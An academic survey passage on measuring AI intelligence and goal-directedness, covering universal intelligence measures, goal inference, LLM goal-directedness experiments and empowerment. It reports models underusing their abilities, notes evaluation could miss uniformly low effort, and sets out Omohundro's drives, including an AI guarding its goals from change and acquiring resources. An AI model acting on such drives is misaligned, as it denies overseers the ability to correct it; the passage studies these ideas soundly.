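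Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that scoring very low on the measure is as hard as scoring very high. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a system that minimises reward into one that maximises it. The lowest possible score therefore belongs to a reward-minimising version of AIXI, which they call its "twin sister". In the coin game, an engineer could reverse the signal so that the reward-avoider receives 1 when it loses and 0 when it wins. It would then win 64% of rounds with no more knowledge of the coins than before.

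Legg and Hutter acknowledge such cases when they call the random agent the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". As with the chess program built to lose, a tester has to know that the system was not trying to fail before interpreting a low score as low intelligence.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, deal with reward-avoiders by allowing negative rewards, down to −1. Every environment then has a mirror image, in which each reward has the opposite sign. They show that some reference machines give every environment the same complexity as its mirror image. On such a machine, a reward-avoider's score is the negative of its reward-seeking twin's.

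If the twin scores 0.3, for example, the avoider scores −0.3, and a tester could ignore the minus sign. Alexander and Hutter compare this to giving the benefit of the doubt to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test, since that is as hard as getting every question right. They decline to choose between the two versions. The signed score measures performance, while its absolute value measures how consistently a system can push its rewards to one extreme or the other.

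### Dependence on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine also affects how much weight each environment gets. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter say this gives their measure some protection against the choice of machine. But a 20-bit difference in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

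Leike and Hutter show how much scores can depend on the choice of machine. In one of their environments, the first action leads permanently to either "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or "hell", where it is always 0. Somebody could design a machine on which this environment's program is so short that the environment carries 99.9% of the total weight. Every policy would then score either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending on its first action. The designer could put AIXI near the bottom of the scale by making its first action the one that leads to hell.

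A similar environment sends a system to hell as soon as it departs from some chosen policy. Giving that environment enough weight can bring almost any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, close to the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone can identify a natural reference machine. One proposal is to admit only machines that a short program can translate to and from an agreed standard machine, but they point out somebody would still have to choose the standard.

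This is the same problem that Molina found in combining benchmarks, and it has little to do with agency. Alexander and Hutter suggest that it could even be useful, because a tester could measure chess intelligence by picking a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs. That score might be informative, but it would no longer measure general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter replied that testers should use simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent systems, and they thought the ranking of simple systems was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. They acknowledged that nobody had yet found an elegant solution.

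Legg and Veness (2011) tried this out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a version of BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so shorter programs automatically get more weight. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, since some would never have finished. For most of the systems they tested, they averaged the rewards from 10,000 sampled programs.

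The weakest of the six systems acted at random. The next, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The last, MC-AIXI, was a practical approximation of AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the systems finished in the order Legg and Veness expected, from the random one at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because it learned slowly, but the order of the others stayed the same.

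Legg and Veness got much the same results when they changed the number of symbols the machine could use, or the order in which it sent the observation and the reward. This is some evidence that small changes to a simple machine do not matter much. However, all the variations used the same language, and a different simple language might favour different systems. Legg and Veness describe the result as only one data point.

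The five systems that did not act at random all sought reward, so the experiment also doesn't show how the measure would score a capable system that doesn't seek reward. Legg and Veness mention a related test by another team, in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. They suspect this was because the environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Another possible explanation is that the people cared less about the rewards.

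### Systems that ignore reward

In the BF experiment, the first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards. Legg and Veness added this bit so that a system acting at random would score zero. But the reversal also gives much more capable systems a score of zero.

Alexander and Hutter prove that any policy that ignores reward scores exactly 0 if the reference machine treats each environment as exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which the sign of every reward is reversed. Reversing the rewards does not change what such a policy does, so whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the mirror image. Equally complex environments have equal weight, so the gains and losses cancel.

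Suppose a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue chooses its moves by looking only at the board. It earns a lot of reward in an environment that rewards winning at chess and punishes losing, but loses just as much in one that does the reverse, so it scores 0, the same as a program that moves at random. The Bayesian reasoner also scores 0 if it always announces the most probable diagnosis, regardless of which answer is rewarded. Ignoring the minus sign, which helped the reward-avoider, does not help these systems because their scores are 0 rather than negative.

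In the original version of the measure, where rewards are never negative, such systems can score above zero, but only to the extent that the environments happen to reward what they would do anyway. In the coin game, one program learned the coin's bias perfectly but cycled through its guesses regardless, and it won exactly as often as the program that guessed at random.

Turning reward into performance is a narrower ability than general intelligence. Because Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the question of agency by supplying the goal through a reward, a system that ignores reward could get the same score as one that knows nothing, even if it answers hard questions in medicine, engineering and law whenever anyone types one in. A defender could say that the low score is right, because Legg and Hutter want to build powerful and flexible machines, and a machine that nobody can direct by rewarding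 it is less flexible. That argument justifies giving zero to a chess computer that ignores reward if the score measures how well a system turns reward into performance, but not if it measures general intelligence.

The drawback is smaller if the thing being tested is a learning procedure. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the measure in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter. They say they do not mean it literally, but use it to think about what happens as the range of tasks widens. They suggest that a tester could restrict the tasks to those of current or future human interest.

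Genewein and colleagues also say that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the right comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure together, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. Engineers design training procedures to change a model in response to a score, so it is fair to expect these procedures to respond to reward. It is less clear that a finished model will treat a number in its input as something to increase. A tester who has only the finished model may therefore learn more by telling it the task.

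## Inferring goals from behaviour and testing for agency first

A system that ignores reward may still be pursuing another goal. A tester could first use separate evidence to establish that the system is an agent and what its goal is, and then score how well it achieves that goal. This would answer the circularity argument even for someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals, provided that the evidence for agency does not depend on how intelligent the system is.

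### Too many goals fit the same behaviour

Machine learning researchers call working out a goal from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, while the inverse problem looks for the reward function behind a given policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, so the inverse problem always has at least one answer. Researchers can exclude that answer by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy does much better than other policies. But most methods assume that the subject acts optimally or makes only random mistakes, and people make systematic ones.

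Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without that assumption. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the subject's skill and all its biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if

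p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. A chess program that loses every game could be playing well with the goal of losing, or badly with the goal of winning. Its planner could also produce the same moves whatever the reward function.

Scientists often deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and describe three trivial pairs that fit any policy:

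- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can build each of these three pairs from π. Any other pair must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than these. Reversing both halves of a sensible explanation also barely changes its complexity. For example, "she plays good chess and wants to win" becomes "she always picks the worst move for her purposes and wants to lose", and both predict the same moves.

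Watching the subject for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They also argue that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the trivial ones, since it has to specify every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of each effect. They argue this part informally and present it as a conjecture, but the rest of their argument is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify the right goal. An observer also needs what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

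### Choices the observer has to make

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make certain choices before applying their four conditions for agency, and they call this set of choices a *reference frame*. If a program uses a neural network to process its inputs, an observer could count the whole network as part of the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the rest as environment. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on how the observer excludes trivial goals, such as a rock's goal of rolling downhill. A thermostat that always responds to the same temperature in the same way is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if the rule linking temperature to output has to change.

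Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That does not quite follow. A seated passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts once the frame is specified. However, physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They also leave open how to choose between frames, although they suggest that predictive power might be the basis.

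Until someone settles this, two laboratories could disagree about whether a system is an agent without disagreeing about anything it does.

### Agent or device

The formal test that Orseau and colleagues propose makes many of these choices explicit. In their terminology, a *device* is a system that an observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. The observer describes an agent by its goal, and assumes that it picks a best action for that goal with some fixed probability. There are many possible descriptions of each kind, and the observer gives each one a weight. The weighted average of the device descriptions, M_d, gives a probability for the outputs that the system actually produced, and the weighted average of the agent descriptions, M_g, gives another. If the observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for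 revising probabilities in the light of evidence) gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves one square at a time around a small maze with a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. Each of their devices follows a rule that picks the next move based only on the previous move and what is directly in front of the triangle. There are 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion such rules. Each of their agents has the goal of reaching one particular balloon, so there are only four possible goals.

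The table shows how well each kind of description predicted various paths. Each figure is a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
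| Takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the path to the magenta balloon, a figure of 11.31 means that the observed moves had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent descriptions, compared with about 1 in 77 million under the device descriptions. The corresponding figures differ by 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 944, so the odds are 944 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. For the circling triangle, the odds are hundreds of millions to one that it is a device.

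The triangle can count as an agent without being efficient, so to this extent the test separates having a goal from being good at achieving it. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds in favour of "agent" were about 98,000 to 1. These odds were much higher than for the direct route to the magenta balloon because the longer path provided more evidence.

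The result depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. The four goals do not include avoiding walls, although Orseau and colleagues note that one might attribute that goal to the wall-following triangle. Another triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. Its figure as a device was 64.49. Its figure as an agent was 92.14 if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, which made it a near-certain device, and 30.30 if the observer allowed for occasional changes, which made it a near-certain agent.

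In an ideal version of the test, the observer would consider every rule that a computer could follow and give more weight to the shorter ones. One such rule is a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device never adds much more than the planner's length to the description. This roughly caps the odds in favour of "agent", however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising rules that take a long time to run. Nearly everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agent descriptions spend planning. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, for instance by doubling it, but the theory doesn't establish that doubling is the right amount.

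### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They count behaviour as goal-directed towards a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, to the extent that one can predict the behaviour by supposing that the system is trying to make U high. Their reference point is random choice, whereas Orseau and colleagues used a mechanical rule.

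Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse chooses a direction once. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not.

To calculate the mouse's score, an observer starts by finding, for each level of success, the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Here those policies are "go towards the cheese with probability p", for every p from 0 to 1. Including all of them allows for agents with any level of skill. The observer then picks the policy that best predicts what the mouse does, and compares its predictions with uniform guessing. Written as a formula, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

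MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy and π′ ranges over the as-random-as-possible policies. D is a decision, n is the number of options, and π′(D) is the probability that π′ assigns to the decision the mouse made, given what it could observe. The sum covers all decisions, and E_π is the average over the mouse's behaviour.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor is the policy with p = 0.8, whose average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing averages log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

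A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from U. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative when the system does worse than chance, much as Alexander and Hutter did for learners that avoid reward.

The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options. One choice between two directions can give at most 0.69, and ten such choices at most 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is goal-directed, not how much agency it has. A thermostat that always switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would score 0.69 for one decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues would be unsure whether the thermostat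 is an agent, because a simple rule predicts its behaviour as well as a goal does, but MEG does not make that comparison.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score when the outcomes considered are its own outputs, because some utility function rewards exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that calculating a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative. The text predictor could have a meaningful score only if its text affected something else that the observer measured.

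### A mouse that cannot smell the cheese

Suppose a mouse wants the cheese as much as any other mouse but has lost its sense of smell. It goes the right way half the time and scores 0. The table compares it with other mice.

| Mouse | Share of trials in which it gets the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the cheese and always smells it | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Wants the cheese and often smells it | 0.80 | 0.19 |
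| Wants the cheese and cannot smell it | 0.50 | 0 |
| Does not care and wanders at random | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always smells the cheese and avoids it | 0.00 | 0.69 |

In this example the share of successful trials, s, completely determines the score:

MEG = log 2 + s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s)

The tester therefore infers agency from the same success rate that they later want to interpret as ability. Suppose the tester counts a mouse as pursuing cheese only if it scores at least 0.1 and gets the cheese more than half the time. To qualify, a mouse has to succeed in about 72% of trials. The tester could then report that every mouse that pursues cheese is fairly good at finding it, but this would be true only because the rule excluded mice that succeeded less often. This is a more exact version of the charge that testers infer a goal from success and then score the same success.

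MacDermott and colleagues avoid this mistake, because they are not measuring intelligence and they say that a lack of evidence that a system is goal-directed does not necessarily mean it isn't. But a tester who used MEG to decide which systems to test would exclude many of the least able agents.

The tester could reduce the problem by using different tasks for the two steps. For example, they could place the cheese in plain sight to find out whether the mouse wants it, then hide it in a maze to test how well the mouse searches. The mouse still needs some ability to pass the easy task, but much less than it needs for the maze. The tester would still miss an agent that could not manage even the easy task.

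### Measuring ability before effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort in a different way. They measure what a language model can do on small tasks and then see how much of that ability it uses on a larger one. They define goal-directedness (GD) as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result)

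All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, however limited they are, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If the mouse cannot smell, its best possible result is the same as the random result, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. This is an improvement on MEG, because nobody could mistake a missing score for evidence that the mouse does not want cheese.

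The experiments take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It is not given the blocks' heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each measurement has a random error, typically 10%, so a careful builder measures each block several times and takes the average.

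Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it the separate task of estimating the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers average 17 and the model's average 16. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

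Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes thought but no measuring. In a third, the model also had to build the towers while the program randomly changed some of its actions and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task was the same, except that the model had to measure the heights itself. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, thirty times for each task and number of blocks.

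Most of the models did not use their full abilities. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores.

Goal-directedness did not simply follow performance. No model was perfect at planning and building the two towers, yet two models scored very highly for goal-directedness because they built about as well as their separate building tests predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when building was its only task, but no better than the others on the full task, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results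 somewhat, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse.

Language models can perform worse on long texts, which could have explained the difference in results between the small and large tasks. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so text length was not the whole explanation.

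The method depends on the model trying hard on the small tasks. Suppose a model measures every block once, whatever the task. Its estimates in the height test will be poor, the simulated builder will make the same errors, and the model will appear to use all its ability. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Their results support this assumption, since many models fell short on the larger tasks. But the method would not detect a model that put equally little effort into every task.

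They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals very well. The method shows how much of its measured ability a system applies to a task somebody else has set, which helps to interpret a low score, but it does not reveal the system's own goal, if it has one.

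### Identifying ability and goal together

Perhaps a tester could infer ability and goal together from many kinds of behaviour, without first establishing either. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits what this can achieve. Their planner includes the system's ability and their reward function is its goal, and a change in one can always be offset by a change in the other. If a mouse runs away from the cheese, it may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese but confuse left with right. Another trial with the cheese elsewhere will fit both explanations if the observer is willing to adjust the account of the mouse's confusion.

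An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how the problem arises in practice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way through grids to a goal square. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its wrong moves in those grids took it towards the key. One could call this a lapse in ability or a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, which fits either description.

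An observer can make progress by restricting the possible explanations. Everitt and colleagues in effect assume that a model has the same ability to measure blocks in a small task and in a large one. This assumption is reasonable, but it is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and no amount of data on block-stacking could prove it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. They derive mathematical bounds on what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone about how the agent will behave in new environments.

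A tester can still discover that a system has an ability. If a model reliably builds the tallest tower when asked for the tallest and the shortest when asked for the shortest, it can tell which blocks are tall. The trivial explanations remain possible, including the one that the model follows this pattern without caring about anything, but all of them imply that it follows the pattern. The ambiguity is more serious when a system fails, because the tester then has to decide whether the planner or the goal is at fault.

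### Whether goal-directedness is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MEG involve odd cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching optimally. The same is true if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

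MacDermott and colleagues answer these cases by proving that a system always scores 0 with respect to a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in a maze without cheese, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence, 0 is correct, because watching a mouse in a maze without cheese cannot show whether it likes cheese. The cases are a good reason to test systems in situations where their choices affect the outcome.

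A harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. For any goal that fits the behaviour, an observer can add another condition and get a more specific goal that fits equally well. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but there will always be others. This hardly matters for many purposes, such as keeping a mouse out of the kitchen, but it matters more if the tester wants to score the mouse on its own goal. A mouse that ignores the mozzarella may have failed to find food, or it may have successfully avoided a cheese it did not want.

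Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG considers one agent in an environment that does not respond to it strategically. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the first can work out what to do only by reasoning about how the second reasons. Exact calculations of this kind quickly become too large to carry out. This seriously limits the use of MEG on systems that interact with people but, as Rajcic and Søgaard recognise, failing to measure goal-directedness in a system does not show that the system lacks it.

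In their view, a score for goal-directedness describes how well a particular formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model. They are open to using such scores as tools if researchers state their assumptions, but would prefer to place systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe features such as persistence, without attributing mental states. This would provide better evidence about how the systems behave, but a tester who wants to know what a system is trying to do would still have to interpret that evidence.

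### Looking inside the system

A mouse that wanders at random instead of going to the cheese may be unable to smell it or may not care about it. We cannot tell which from its behaviour, but we might be able to from its brain activity. If that activity tracks the position of the cheese, the mouse is probably not trying to reach it. If nothing in the brain tracks the cheese, the mouse may not know where to go.

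Arghal and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a *probe*, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as the model represents it. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly and typically placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. They then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against the reconstructed one, and found that on average 57.9% were right there. This suggests that the model often failed because it represented the grid imprecisely rather than because it had stopped heading for the goal.

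The evidence has some gaps. The model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, so the probe captured only part of what guided them. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choice of move only by editing its internal activity in every layer at once, so they could not show that the map they had found caused the moves. Also, representing where the goal square is does not amount to wanting to get there.

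Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave any recognisable trace inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. They think this is because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, but they concede that the type of classifier could also explain the failure. They looked at raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues looked at a network's activity as it processed a particular grid, and that activity may hold more evidence of goals.

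*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* uses a more theoretical criterion, which is whether one can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and a goal. The mouse without a sense of smell could pass, because it can be interpreted as believing that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, which makes both directions equally good. Unfortunately, the mouse that does not care could pass on the same interpretation. The criterion also excludes any agent that fails to choose the best action given its own beliefs and goal, though the paper does not claim that all agents are rational.

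Kagan and colleagues propose to set behaviour aside and examine how a system processes information. They argue that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency, and that it is also unreliable, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They divide systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems react to their current input and have no memory.
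- **Class II** systems have internal states, so that past inputs can affect their responses, but they always process information by the same rule.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

According to Kagan and colleagues, a system must be Class III to be an agent, but being Class III is not enough. A tester could check whether a system is Class III without measuring its success at anything, so this condition avoids the problem of the mouse that cannot smell.

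It is hard to decide what counts as a system's rule. Suppose a thermostat raises its own setting by a degree whenever someone opens a window. One could say that its rule has changed, or that it has always followed a slightly longer rule in which the setting is one of its internal states. Any system whose rule changes in a lawful way can be described either way. A finished language model has fixed weights, which suggests Class II, but each word it produces affects how it responds to the next input, and an observer could call that a change of rule. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, although both switch between fully on and fully off. Abel and colleagues made much the same point about adaptation, so examining the mechanism does not remove the need to choose a frame.

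The classification also gives no information about a system's goal. A tester who knows a system is in Class III would still have to infer its goal in some other way before scoring the system.

### Scoring a system on its own goal

Even if a tester overcame all these difficulties and knew each system's goals exactly, a test that scored systems on how fully they achieved those goals would rank a thermostat above a medical researcher trying to cure every form of cancer. The thermostat nearly always achieves its goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, whereas the researcher will almost certainly fail.

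The tester would have to adjust for difficulty, which MEG does to some extent. MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for the best policies in a small grid with a cliff and a goal area, which they enlarged from one square to four. As the goal became easier to reach, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because success was weaker evidence that anything was aiming for it. But to compare the thermostat's goal with the researcher's, a tester has to decide how much harder it is to cure cancer than to heat a room, and neither goal provides a common scale.

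Breadth is another problem. A chess program may have only one goal of its own, and its success at that goal shows nothing about what else it can do. To find out, the tester has to give it other tasks and score it by standards that do not come from its own goals.

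## Measures that name no particular goal: resources, control and optimisation

People can judge something useful without having a particular task in mind. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no wine to open. Money, health and freedom are useful in the same way. A tester who does not know a system's goal could therefore score how well the system secures things that would help with almost any goal.

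### Paperclips and staples

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a definition of this kind in 2025. Her example is a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would be wrong to call this system stupid because it makes hardly any staples. Similarly, a test that scores every system by one fixed standard, such as the reward in Legg and Hutter's measure, gives too low a score to any system that is good at pursuing something else.

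Taylor points out that a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would behave alike for a long time. Both would need energy, and very capable ones might harness the energy of stars. They would differ mainly at the end, in what they made. Taylor suggests scoring what they have in common, and defines an agent's intelligence as the extent to which it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which are means to almost any final goal. The word "tends" means that an agent whose strategy would succeed in most environments still counts as intelligent if bad luck makes it fail in the real one.

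A system that ignores the tester's reward could do well under this definition if it gathered energy and knowledge for some purpose of its own.

### Omohundro's drives

Taylor takes the idea of such goals from Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. A system that seeks a goal has a reason to model its own workings and improve them. To improve itself consistently, it needs to be clear about its goals, so it will tend to express them as a utility function. It will usually protect that function from change, since a later version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. It will also try to avoid harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

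Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's argument intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give it a mathematical form.

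Omohundro wanted to warn people about the dangers of advanced AI, not to measure intelligence. His prediction about intelligent agents does not automatically make a good test for them, because unintelligent things can fit it too. A wildfire, for example, acquires fuel and uses it to acquire more. Testing it in many environments would expose its limits, because it can do nothing about a river or prolonged rain. An invasive weed that thrives in many climates would be harder to rule out.

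The tester also has to decide how much each resource counts. Suppose one system ends a trial with a fishing boat and another with a tractor. The boat is more useful for goals that involve fish and the tractor for goals that involve wheat, so without knowing something about the systems' goals, the tester may be unable to say which has gained more. The problem shrinks if one system ends up owning nearly everything, because it can then both fish and farm, but most systems that anyone wants to test are far from owning that much.

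### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had already proposed a common scale for different kinds of advantage in 2005, in a paper also titled *Empowerment*. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Similarly, players of the board game Othello improved their strategy when they realised the value of having many available moves.

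They treat a system's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as the signal that arrives. *Empowerment* is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the signal can carry about the message:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is the sensor reading after the last of them. The mutual information I(A; S) measures how much the reading reduces an observer's uncertainty about which actions the system took. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, p(a), including ways the system would never use.

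If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the system can tell apart. A robot that can step from a hall into any of four rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The same robot in a locked cupboard stays there whatever it does, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Giving it ten buttons that do nothing would leave its empowerment at 0.

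Unreliable actions reduce the figure. A switch that always turns a lamp on or off as intended gives 1 bit. If it does the opposite 10% of the time, it gives 0.53 bits, and if it does the opposite half the time, it gives none. The robot also has to sense the result, so a lamp in a room it can never see adds nothing.

Salge and colleagues describe how this works in a maze, where a robot can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. Over five steps it has 3,125 sequences of actions, but many end on the same square. The robot can reach 61 squares from the middle of a large open floor, which gives 5.9 bits, but only 21 from a corner, which gives 4.4 bits.

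### From a situation to a test

Empowerment describes the situation a system is in, and its formula has no variable for the system's goal or skill. A grandmaster and a beginner playing White have the same 20 legal first moves, so over one move they have the same empowerment, 4.3 bits. A thermostat wired backwards has as much empowerment as one that works, because either could turn the heating on or off. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that the maximum in the formula scores a state and does not model what anyone will do.

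A test of intelligence would therefore have to measure whether the system moves towards situations with high empowerment. The tester could put the robot in a corner of the maze and see whether it heads for open floor. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, but they say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

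Even if the hypothesis is true, it applies only to organisms with nothing particular to do. A robot carrying medicine to a patient at the end of a dead-end corridor has to move somewhere with fewer options, so during the trip it would score worse than a robot that stood in the lobby. Salge and colleagues recognise that a program that maximises empowerment will not seek out a state where empowerment is low, even if somebody wants it to go there.

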